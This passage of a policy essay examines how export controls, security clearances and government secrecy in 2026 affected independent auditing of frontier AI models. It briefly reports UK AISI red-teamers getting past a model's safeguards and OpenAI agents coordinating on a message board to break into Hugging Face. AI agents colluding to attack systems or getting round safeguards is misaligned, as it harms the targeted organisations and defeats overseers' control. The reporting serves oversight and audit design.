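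The rule does not cover American citizens, green card holders or people with refugee status or asylum. It also exempts published information, so auditors of any nationality can study a model whose weights anyone can download.

In ordinary times, export controls rarely keep a British or Indian auditor away from a model, because most software and technical information can go to those countries without a licence. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to model weights, but according to Mayer Brown, the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Advanced chips are more sensitive, and an AAL-4 team that takes them apart to look for tampering may learn controlled details of their design. Its foreign members could therefore need licences that colleagues who only test models do not. Chinese and Russian citizens face stricter rules on many kinds of technology.

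The licence requirement in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic made none of these distinctions and applied to every foreign person in every country. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries. The ban made no exception for auditors. Anthropic's British engineers could not lawfully use the model their company had built, and a British auditor working at Anthropic's offices would have been barred from using it too.

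Anthropic could have applied for a licence for a named auditor, but agencies have up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary application, and the controls lasted 18 days.

The partial exemption of 26 June would have helped only auditors whose employer was a trusted partner, and only with Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic has said Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. For four days, a foreign employee of a trusted partner was allowed to use the version with fewer safeguards but not the public one. An audit firm that was not a trusted partner could not let its foreign staff use either.

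It was also unclear whether the letter covered green card holders. Mayer Brown describes it as covering foreign persons, a legal term that excludes them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence institute RUSI, quotes it as covering "any foreign national", which in everyday English includes them. A cautious developer would have kept green card holders off the audit until the department clarified this.

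Greenberg Traurig warns that a deemed export can happen indirectly, when foreign employees or contractors use a tool that passes their requests to a controlled model. So even an American audit firm whose staff shared such a tool for testing would have had to find out every user's nationality and block the foreign ones, or switch the tool off.

### Which foreign testers lost access

UK AISI was testing Fable 5 just before the order. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, as writing on 9 June that the team had found a way past the model's safeguards "within a few hours of access". Two more days of work had made the attack sometimes succeed on longer tasks. Anthropic disabled the model on 12 June.

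The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article does not mention UK AISI, but the institute very probably lost access to both models. The letter made no exception for allied testers, Washington refused to grant one, and Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone.

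*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access while some American companies kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

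Security clearances did not protect people from losing access to Mythos 5. Parts of the NSA, whose staff are among the most thoroughly vetted people in the American government, also lost access in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

In September, foreign testers were again denied access, this time without an export order. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before its launch, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-launch testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said the request was made "because they're American companies".

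In October, Britain announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. The request was harder to plan for than the June letter. Lawyers can read a licence requirement and a court can strike it down, but when a developer honours an informal request, it breaks no rule and the tester has nothing to appeal against.

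### A team of four

Suppose an American developer hires a private audit team with four members:

- an American with a Top Secret clearance
- an American with no clearance
- a Briton with Developed Vetting
- an Indian citizen with no clearance and no green card.

The developer is willing to show the auditors everything it owns. An order like the one in June would name the model under audit, and the final report has a classified annex on the government's hacking test.

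| Team member | Situation | Model weights | Classified threshold | Staff interviews | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared American | Either | Yes | If the NSA accepts the need to know | Yes | All of it, if the need to know covers the annex |
| Uncleared American | Either | Yes | No | Yes, on unclassified subjects | Without the annex |
| Cleared Briton | Ordinary times | Yes, unless a licence is needed | If the NSA also agrees to release it to Britain | Yes, on subjects that need no licence | Annex only if released to Britain |
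| Cleared Briton | June-style control | No, without a licence | As in ordinary times | Yes, but not on the model's technical details | As in ordinary times, minus those details |
| Uncleared Indian | Ordinary times | Yes, unless a licence is needed | No | Yes, on unclassified subjects that need no licence | Without the annex |
| Uncleared Indian | June-style control | No, without a licence | No | Yes, but not on the model's technical details | Without the annex or those details |

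The entries for interviews and reports under a control rest partly on judgement. The June letter restricted the models and did not cover conversations about how the company makes decisions. But a conversation with an engineer can reveal technology as easily as a document can, and a developer facing criminal penalties would share much less than the law allowed.

Under an export control, the NSA could lawfully give a cleared British auditor the secret threshold while the Commerce Department barred that auditor from the model the threshold applied to.

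In ordinary times the team can do nearly all its work together. Only the threshold has to be handled separately, and a single cleared member may be enough for that. Government testers have had generous access in such times. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers versions from several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information.

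Under a control, half the team has to stop examining the model. If the Briton leads the audit, the person who must sign the conclusion can no longer look at the evidence. If the Indian member is the only specialist in the model's internal workings, the Americans may be allowed to see the weights but have nobody to interpret them. Some of the developer's foreign engineers may also be unable to demonstrate the system they are describing.

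The table assumes that the developer can check each auditor's nationality. Anthropic could not do this for its customers in June, but four auditors visiting a developer's office can show their passports.

### For and against requiring clearances

By law, anyone who reads classified material needs a clearance or must qualify for one of the narrow exceptions. Whether everyone on an AAL-4 team should have a clearance is still an open question.

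There is a real argument that auditors should hold security clearances. At the upper assurance levels, they have access to every model a developer owns, and they may later audit its competitors. A foreign intelligence service would learn more by recruiting one such auditor than by recruiting most individual engineers. A background investigation looks for weaknesses that spies exploit, such as debt, secrets and divided loyalties, and the government keeps checking people after it clears them. Officials and developers might also speak more freely to cleared auditors.

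A security clearance is a judgement about character, not security skills. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files in 2013. An honest auditor can also lose control of an access key, as METR did in August. To protect material that belongs to the developer, Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored, developer-issued devices, work on the developer's premises, liability for breaches, and professional penalties for auditors who mishandle what they see. They also suggest splitting an audit among people who each see only part of the company. None of these protections depends on nationality, and several would guard against carelessness as well as disloyalty.

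Requiring every auditor to have a clearance would shrink an already small pool of experts. Suppose 40 people in the world can competently test a frontier model's hacking ability, 25 of them are American, and 10 of the Americans have clearances. If half of those 10 have recently worked for the developer, only 5 are independent of it. AAL-4 calls for several independent teams, and 5 people cannot fill even two teams of three.

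These numbers are invented, but the field is international. The Brundage report has 48 authors, and about a third of them gave affiliations in Britain, Canada, France or Germany. Affiliation doesn't establish citizenship, and many of the authors are not auditors, but an all-American team would probably miss a good deal of the available talent. Some Americans would decline too, because cleared people have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, which is a nuisance for a researcher whose nearest colleagues work in London. The loss may grow if outside evaluators need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, which RUSI expects.

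Clearances also let the sponsoring government choose the auditors. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outside bodies should not normally review the merits of a refusal. A contractor's employee who is refused one can usually ask for a hearing, but an organisation without a sponsor has no decision to appeal.

The government can use this power against people who have done nothing wrong. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election while running CISA. Few of the company's employees had clearances, so the order did little immediate damage. A similar order against an audit firm with three cleared experts would stop all its classified work.

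The Pentagon has a conflict of interest over Anthropic. In February 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Brennan Center, *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026). The two have been in court since. Yet the Pentagon's own agency would investigate most applicants for an Anthropic audit team. There is no evidence that it would treat them unfairly, but readers of a favourable or damning report could reasonably wonder how officials had chosen the auditors.

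Finally, a clearance limits what an auditor can publish. Everyone who receives classified information signs a lifelong promise not to disclose it, and people with access to the most sensitive intelligence also promise to submit related writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without submitting it for review, even though the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

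An auditor under such a promise could find it hard to criticise the government's own test. Suppose a cleared auditor concludes that the NSA set its threshold too high and that dangerous models are passing. The auditor's explanation would contain the threshold, so officials could lawfully remove the explanation and leave only the complaint. American rules forbid classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, and a cleared person may challenge a classification. But the agency that made the mistake decides first, and months may pass before anyone overturns its decision.

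These burdens are too heavy to impose on people who will never open a classified document. A sensible rule would require clearances only for team members who see classified material. Anyone who reads the classified threshold would need one, but a colleague who reconstructs chip-hours from the developer's records would not, unless those records are also classified.

### A small cleared cell

A team of twelve could include a cell of three cleared members to handle the classified questions, while the other nine examine the models, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues point to a similar arrangement in company mergers, the "clean team", whose members see a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

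The weak point is the message from the cell back to the team. The lead auditor has to rely on it without seeing what lies behind it, and the agency may want to edit it. One solution is to agree on the possible messages before the work starts, for example:

- the classified evidence supports the team's conclusion
- the classified evidence contradicts it
- the classified evidence makes no difference
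- the cell did not get the evidence it asked for.

The agency would review the four sentences once, before anyone knew which would apply, so it could not soften an unwelcome answer later. The choice among them would also reveal at most two bits of information, about as much as two yes-or-no answers. The fourth sentence is the most useful, because without it an agency could withhold documents the cell needed and let the public assume that the cell had found nothing wrong.

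The cell should have members from at least two organisations, so that it could keep working if one employer lost its clearance. If the agency blocked all four sentences, the lead auditor would have to say that the classified part of the audit had no result.

A cell solves the problem of government secrets, but not the restrictions that a June-style control would place on the Briton and the Indian. To work within those, the team also needs to divide its work by nationality. Foreign members could write the test questions and scoring rules in advance, and Americans could run the tests. If the foreign members then received only the scores, their use of the controlled model would be much less direct than typing questions into it. It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department would accept even this, because it has not said what counts as indirect use.

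### Federally funded research centres as assessors

In the United States, federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits run for a government sponsor, already employ many cleared experts who are not civil servants. The Federation of American Scientists' October proposal for outside assessors of the government's hacking test names three besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity.

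The template is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Outside assessors examine a service, and an agency decides whether to authorise it.

This is probably the quickest remedy for the hacking threshold. The centres could start without waiting for clearances, and a specialist at one of them could tell whether the NSA had left out an important technique. The centres could also supply the cleared cell in a private audit.

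The centres are less suited to a full audit. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, which keeps developers' money out but also means that a private lead auditor would need the sponsor's approval to hire one. The centres' existing relationships with the testing agencies, which the Federation counts as an advantage, would save time, but a laboratory that had helped the NSA write a benchmark would then be assessing its own work. The government could avoid that by choosing a centre that had no part in the benchmark. For nuclear questions it could use the Energy Department's laboratories, several of which are research centres of the same kind under a different sponsor.

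The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", with eligibility based on what an organisation does. It has critical infrastructure companies in mind, but the proposal matters at least as much to auditors, because the exemption of 26 June covered trusted partners' foreign employees. The status currently has no published criteria, so an audit firm cannot know how to qualify. If NIST listed independent auditing among the qualifying functions, a firm could apply before the next control, and its British staff might be able to keep working while that control was in force.

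### Work on the developer's premises and faster clearance

Auditors who work on the developer's computers at its offices cannot easily take model weights away. This addresses most concerns about theft, and a developer that fears leaks may show auditors more on site than it would send them.

It does much less about the legal barriers. Under the deemed export rule, showing a foreign auditor controlled information on a screen in San Francisco counts as an export, just as emailing it to London does. A government official also cannot bring classified papers to an ordinary office. Some developers have approved rooms because they serve defence and intelligence customers, and a cleared cell could use those. But the auditors would then depend on the company for the room, the locks and the computers, which is awkward when they are trying to find out whether it is deceiving them. A government site or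 a research centre would be better.

Agencies can shorten the eight-month wait by granting an interim clearance after the first checks, sometimes within weeks, though it does not give access to every kind of material. They can also accept a clearance that another agency has already granted. The Department of Homeland Security has long sponsored clearances for people in private companies that run critical infrastructure, so that it can warn them about threats. These people do not need a government contract. Officials could extend that programme to AI auditors, who would then have a sponsor.

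The cheapest improvement is to clear auditors before an audit needs them. The investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs several thousand dollars, so the government could clear a pool of 50 auditors for a few hundred thousand dollars, less than the price of many AAL-1 audits. The pool should be larger than any one audit needs, because an agency has less control over the result when it must choose among 50 cleared experts than when it decides whether to clear the only three available. The developer and the lead auditor could each strike names from the pool, and a random draw could pick the team from those left.

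None of this speeds up the process for foreign auditors. The closest equivalent for them is an export licence that the developer obtains in advance for named auditors, covering current and future models. If the Commerce Department then imposed a control that recognised existing licences, those auditors would avoid the 90-day wait. But the department can suspend or revoke a licence, and it could write its next letter to override existing ones. Only Congress could give foreign auditors firmer protection, for instance by exempting accredited auditors from allied countries and requiring the department to justify any exclusion to a judge.

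## Legitimacy: when a government's involvement makes an audit more credible

Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. An auditor asks people to act on a verdict they cannot check, although it doesn't rule them. Applied to audits, sociological legitimacy means that the people who must rely on the verdict accept it, and normative legitimacy means that they have good reason to.

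An inspection can be accurate and still fail to convince the government whose decision matters most. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong, and the United States invaded within days. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

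The German payments company Wirecard is the opposite case, because a government's involvement made a false audit more credible. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years, until the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The Financial Times had been reporting irregularities well before then, and in 2019 the German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

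### Four audiences

The public can read an audit's verdict but usually not the evidence behind it, so people have to judge the auditor by who chose it, who pays it, and whether it has ever published something its sponsors disliked.

Rival developers care more about whether an auditor applies the same test to everyone and keeps their secrets from competitors.

Other states want assurance that the developer's home government did not influence the audit's result. An ally may accept a good account of how the auditors worked, while a rival will probably want its own inspectors.

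The US Federal Rules of Evidence give government findings an advantage in court. A civil court can admit the factual findings of a legally authorised government investigation without calling the investigators as witnesses. A private auditor normally has to send an expert to testify, and the judge may examine the expert's methods first. But the other side can keep a government report out by showing that the circumstances make it untrustworthy, and political interference would be an obvious ground.

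Adding an official to the team can alarm some audiences even as it pleases others. For example, a Pentagon engineer might reassure an American judge but worry a French ministry.

### The argument for a government, tested on 2026

The case that a government adds legitimacy rests on three premises:

- **Legal mandate.** Officials act under powers that an elected legislature gave them, while a private auditor has only a contract.
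- **Public accountability.** Voters, legislators and judges can find out what officials did and correct it.
- **No payment from the developer.** Officials do not lose income if they upset the company they are auditing.

If all three are true, people have good reason to accept the verdict as well as a habit of accepting it.

The US government had a weak legal mandate for testing AI models in 2026. The Commerce Department set up the centre now called CAISSI in 2023 without a statute defining its job. The framework for testing models before release rests on Executive Order 14409, which Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, describes as a use of broad executive discretion to try to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, filed a lawsuit whose *Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials have never named a statute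 authorising the framework.

The administration can reasonably reply that an agency hardly needs a special law to accept a developer's invitation to test a model. That reply is weaker for the selection of trusted partners, because the decision affects competitors who never agreed to anything. It also fails if developers cannot really refuse, and the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

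The premise about payment has the most support, since Congress, rather than developers, funds CAISSI. But METR, the best-known private auditor, also takes no payment for its assessments, so the government's advantage over it is small. Officials can also have reasons other than money to favour a company. The White House told ABC News that President Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI", his term for AI, and an official who wants American developers to win has a motive to assess them leniently.

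Accountability is the premise that 2026 tested hardest, first at CAISSI and then over the framework.

### CAISSI's directors and its missing reports

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became head of the centre in April 2026 and lost the job four days later. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. That suspicion is drawn from press reports and has not been established as fact.

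Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his departure as a resignation. Khanna also calls it a resignation, but cites reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, and asks Lutnick to justify their removal. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has since served as CAISI's acting director.

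This record matters even if nobody pressures a director, because a director who could lose their job within a week has reason to consider who will dislike a finding before signing it.

In late 2024 the centre had published tests of two American models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which it ran jointly with its British counterpart. According to Gizmodo, Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was one of the officials who told it to stop in June 2026. The pause was supposed to last while officials put the executive order into effect.

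NIST did release the Kimi K3 study in July, but the study did not name the American models. Khanna adds that the centre has stopped reporting how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, although the administration had asked for that research in its own AI Action Plan.

Keeping quiet about American models could be innocent, since a report that named the best one at hacking would show thieves which weights to steal. But it also spares American companies embarrassment, and an outsider cannot tell which motive is at work. The complaint is not partisan, since Budd, who raised it in June, is a Republican.

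ABC News contrasts the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The president chooses the head of that agency too, but anyone can compare its safety ratings with its test data and with what happens on the road. Pressuring the agency to change a rating would therefore risk exposure. CAISI's unpublished results can't be checked this way, so they lack that protection against pressure.

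### Moving closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says they were due to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

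In November two former officials told ABC News that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. An informal arrangement also leaves few records of who asked for what, so an investigator would later struggle to find out whether anyone had changed a finding.

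However, closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which matters for a body with such a small budget, although Congress would still have to approve the money. It might also make the centre more useful, because the White House now makes many of the decisions about frontier models and test results do little good if they never reach it.

All of this makes CAISSI a better adviser. An adviser only needs the trust of the person it advises, and can speak to them in private, but an auditor has to convince people who may distrust that person. One body could do both jobs under a rule like the one for US employment figures. The president's economic advisers see the figures the day before release, but the statisticians publish them on a date set long in advance, and officials may not comment on them before then. If CAISSI had to publish its verdict on a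 fixed schedule, with secrets removed, it could work much more closely with the president without losing outsiders' trust.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official said they had met the deadline but declined to describe the framework's contents. Some things are unclassified, the official told Axios, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft, and several large companies went to Washington the next day to review the text. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it.

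Protect Democracy argues that secret rules disable the usual checks, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and a company that officials leave out cannot learn why. The complaint then makes an awkward comparison between this secrecy and the public accounts of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published their own the same day. METR and Redwood had worked through about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board, some 700 of which joined the attack.

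So within about six weeks the public had learned a good deal about one company's worst failure, but still knew almost nothing about the government's rules for testing the next model. This comparison makes private auditing look a little better than it is, because OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood in, and another company might not.

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A public list of trusted partners would show attackers where they could steal access to a dangerous model. Developers would also be slower to share customer lists with an office that might publish them. Neither reason justifies hiding procedures such as how officials choose partners or how a developer can dispute a decision.

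In September, 28 groups signed a letter asking President Trump to release the framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions. On competition, they worried mainly that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. A small developer that has not seen the framework cannot prepare to be audited against it.

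### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. Protect Democracy used it to seek records from Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The group did not ask for the classified hacking test or threshold.

- **7 August 2026:** It filed its requests.
- **1 September:** It sued, having received no records.
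- **Mid-September:** It received 132 pages from the science office. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly all the substance was blacked out. Protect Democracy also narrowed its request to four categories of records.
- **30 October:** Cairncross's office, answering for all four, refused to release any part of the 30 further records it had found.

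The refusal came despite an agreement that the two sides had struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government did have to provide an index describing what it was holding back. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

| Withheld record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
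|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

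The first ground is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified. Either someone classified the framework after the White House described it as unclassified, or it contains classified passages that the official overlooked, or the exemption does not apply. American rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part. If the whole framework is now classified, an auditor without a clearance can no longer read the rules that a developer claims to have followed.

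The index also shows that when officials had to identify a record showing the legal authority for the framework, they named the draft order, which they withheld as privileged. They said they kept the trusted partners secret because the names came from customer lists submitted in confidence. This suggests that being a customer of a large developer already helps an organisation get early access. If so, independent auditors are at a disadvantage, because they are usually not big customers.

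By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds. A judge can read the documents in private before deciding, although American judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security.

The lawsuit has been quick by the standards of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Protect Democracy received its refusal in 84 days, but Anthropic launched another model in that time.

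Cairncross helped to stop CAISSI's publications, his office refused to release the framework, and the centre's staff were due to report to him and one other official. He may have good reasons each time, but an outsider who doubts one of his decisions has to rely on him for evidence about the others.

### The NSA sets the threshold and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists reads the executive order as letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and apply it, and argues that this weakens the framework's credibility.

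Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 62. If the same office controls both the threshold and the score, it can raise the threshold to 65 after seeing the score, and nobody outside will know. It could do this to spare a favoured developer, or for a good reason, such as discovering that the test was too easy. Either way, "below the threshold" would no longer mean what it meant for the previous model.

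The NSA also has a stake in where the threshold is set. It breaks into foreign computer networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to it. A low threshold would put more models in the category that developers share with the government before anyone else. This conflict of interest doesn't show that the director would set the threshold too low.

Many respected regulators both set standards and apply them, and splitting the NSA's role would give half of it to an agency that knows less about hacking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides what evidence a new drug needs and then judges whether the maker has supplied it. This double role is tolerable because the FDA publishes most of its standards, gives reasons for its decisions and can be taken to court. The NSA's role under the White House order has none of these safeguards.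 Under Section 5(c), which is standard wording, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and the order provides no appeal.

The NSA could fix the worst of this without revealing the threshold or giving up either job. Before each round of tests, it could publish a hash (the kind of digital fingerprint that protects an auditor's logs) of the threshold combined with a long random number. If the hash covered only the threshold, anyone could work it out by trying every value from 0 to 100. A cleared inspector could later check the threshold the NSA had used against the published hash. This would reveal whether someone had changed the threshold, but not whether it had been wrong from the start. The Federation's proposal for outside assessors would be more useful for detecting that.

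### An auditor that is also a customer and an opponent

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys AI models and has been fighting Anthropic in court since designating the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for "any lawful purpose", as quoted by Gizmodo.

In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

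The two results are legally compatible because the statutes differ, but they give the public mixed evidence about the government's good faith. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, counts the dispute among the reasons not to trust the administration blindly. A supporter of the designation could answer that a customer may refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and that the appeals court has found the Pentagon's use of its powers lawful.

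An audit could help assess the argument that persuaded the majority. Whether a developer can alter or switch off a model already running on a military network is partly a technical question, and an auditor could test it. But the Pentagon's own testers would be a poor choice, since the Pentagon is a party to the case.

Suspicion also makes an honest verdict less informative. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and an impartial test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 67 per cent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose readers think there is a 50 per cent chance that officials would have flagged this developer's model whatever the test showed. For those readers, the chance that the flagged model is dangerous is only 29 per cent.

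A government's clearance of a model is less credible when the government is also a customer. If an impartial test clears a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5 per cent. If readers see an even chance that officials would have cleared it anyway because their own departments wanted to use it, the figure is about 14 per cent. Even if the officials ran a perfect test, readers who cannot see the evidence would be right to discount the result.

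Every large government will buy frontier AI, so none can remove this conflict of interest entirely. A government can reduce it by giving agencies that buy models, or that are suing a developer, no say in the verdict on that developer.

### Remedies for secrecy and for political pressure

Secrecy and political pressure are different problems, and an office can have either without the other. Most safeguards work mainly against one of the two.

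| Safeguard | Against secrecy | Against political pressure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Strong, if it requires publication | Moderate | Officials can cut budgets or ignore duties |
| Fixed-term head | None | Weak to moderate | The president may still be able to dismiss the head |
| Published criteria | Strong | Moderate, because departures are visible | Developers may aim just below the line |
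| Appeal | Moderate, because officials must give reasons | Strong against harsh verdicts | Nobody appeals against a lenient one |
| Reports to the legislature | Moderate | Depends on who controls it | Allies of the president may not ask questions |
| Cleared legislators or inspectors general | Partial, because a few outsiders see the secrets | Moderate | They cannot tell the public what they saw |
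| Second auditor outside the executive | Moderate, if it can publish | Strong | It needs access, staff and clearances |

A statute can make an office responsible for testing without ensuring that the public sees the results. In 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, Congress made the Pentagon's testing office responsible for testing weapons under live fire. The office survives, but Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has dropped its public reports, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier proposed cutting $300 million from it. A law on AI testing should therefore specify what the tester must publish and when, as well as establish the tester. The three bills before Congress would all put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, where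 CAISI already is, so they would not by themselves create any distance from the president.

A four-year term did not protect Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner who oversaw American employment figures. President Trump dismissed her in August 2025, hours after the release of a weak jobs report. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot shield the single head of an agency with significant executive power from such dismissals. Legal protection would be more likely to stand, though not certain to, for the head of a body that only tests models and publishes results, with no power to fine or block anyone. McEntarfer's case also shows the value of a fixed publication date, because the figures were already out when she was dismissed.

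The administration could publish criteria tomorrow in a seven-page document, after removing anything genuinely secret. Published criteria also restrain political pressure to some extent, because a company that meets them and is turned away has grounds to complain. They work least well for tests, where a developer could train a model to score just under a published threshold, but this problem hardly arises for rules on who can become a trusted partner.

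A developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly needs to be able to appeal to someone other than those officials. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy doesn't rule this out. But appeals can correct only verdicts that are too strict, because no developer would challenge a finding that its model was safe. The people a lenient verdict would harm don't know about it and probably could not sue.

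**Reports to the legislature.** Members of Congress can read classified reports without a clearance because of their office, but their staff need one. From January 2027 Democrats will control the committees, which can subpoena the framework and question CAISSI's staff. This is a real check, but it depends on who wins elections. A Congress run by the president's allies had the same powers in the summer of 2026 and did not get the framework published.

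Legislators with access to classified information can correct errors quietly, but they have trouble warning anyone else. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not reveal the interpretation, and the public learned of it only two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can investigate on their own initiative and often publish their reports. The president can dismiss them but must give Congress 30 days' notice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen without that notice. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Commerce Department and the NSA each have an inspector general, but the White House offices run by Cairncross and Kratsios do not. This matters for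 CAISSI because moving testers into those offices could put much of their work outside any inspector general's authority.

Adding a second auditor helps only if the same person can't put pressure on both. If each of two independent auditors has a 20 per cent chance of giving way to pressure, the chance that both do is 4 per cent. If the same president can dismiss both, the chance that both give way may be close to 20 per cent. The federally funded research centres partly solve this problem, because they are independent of developers, though they still depend on the Pentagon.

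The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is more independent of the president. Its head serves a fifteen-year term and can be removed only by Congress. Because Congress holds that removal power, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that it cannot give the head executive powers. The office therefore could not block a model or fine a developer, but it would not need to do either to audit the government's testing. It would need a few AI specialists with security clearances, a right to see CAISSI's and the NSA's test records, and permission to publish one sentence on whether those records support the official verdict.

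## Auditing a developer across several jurisdictions

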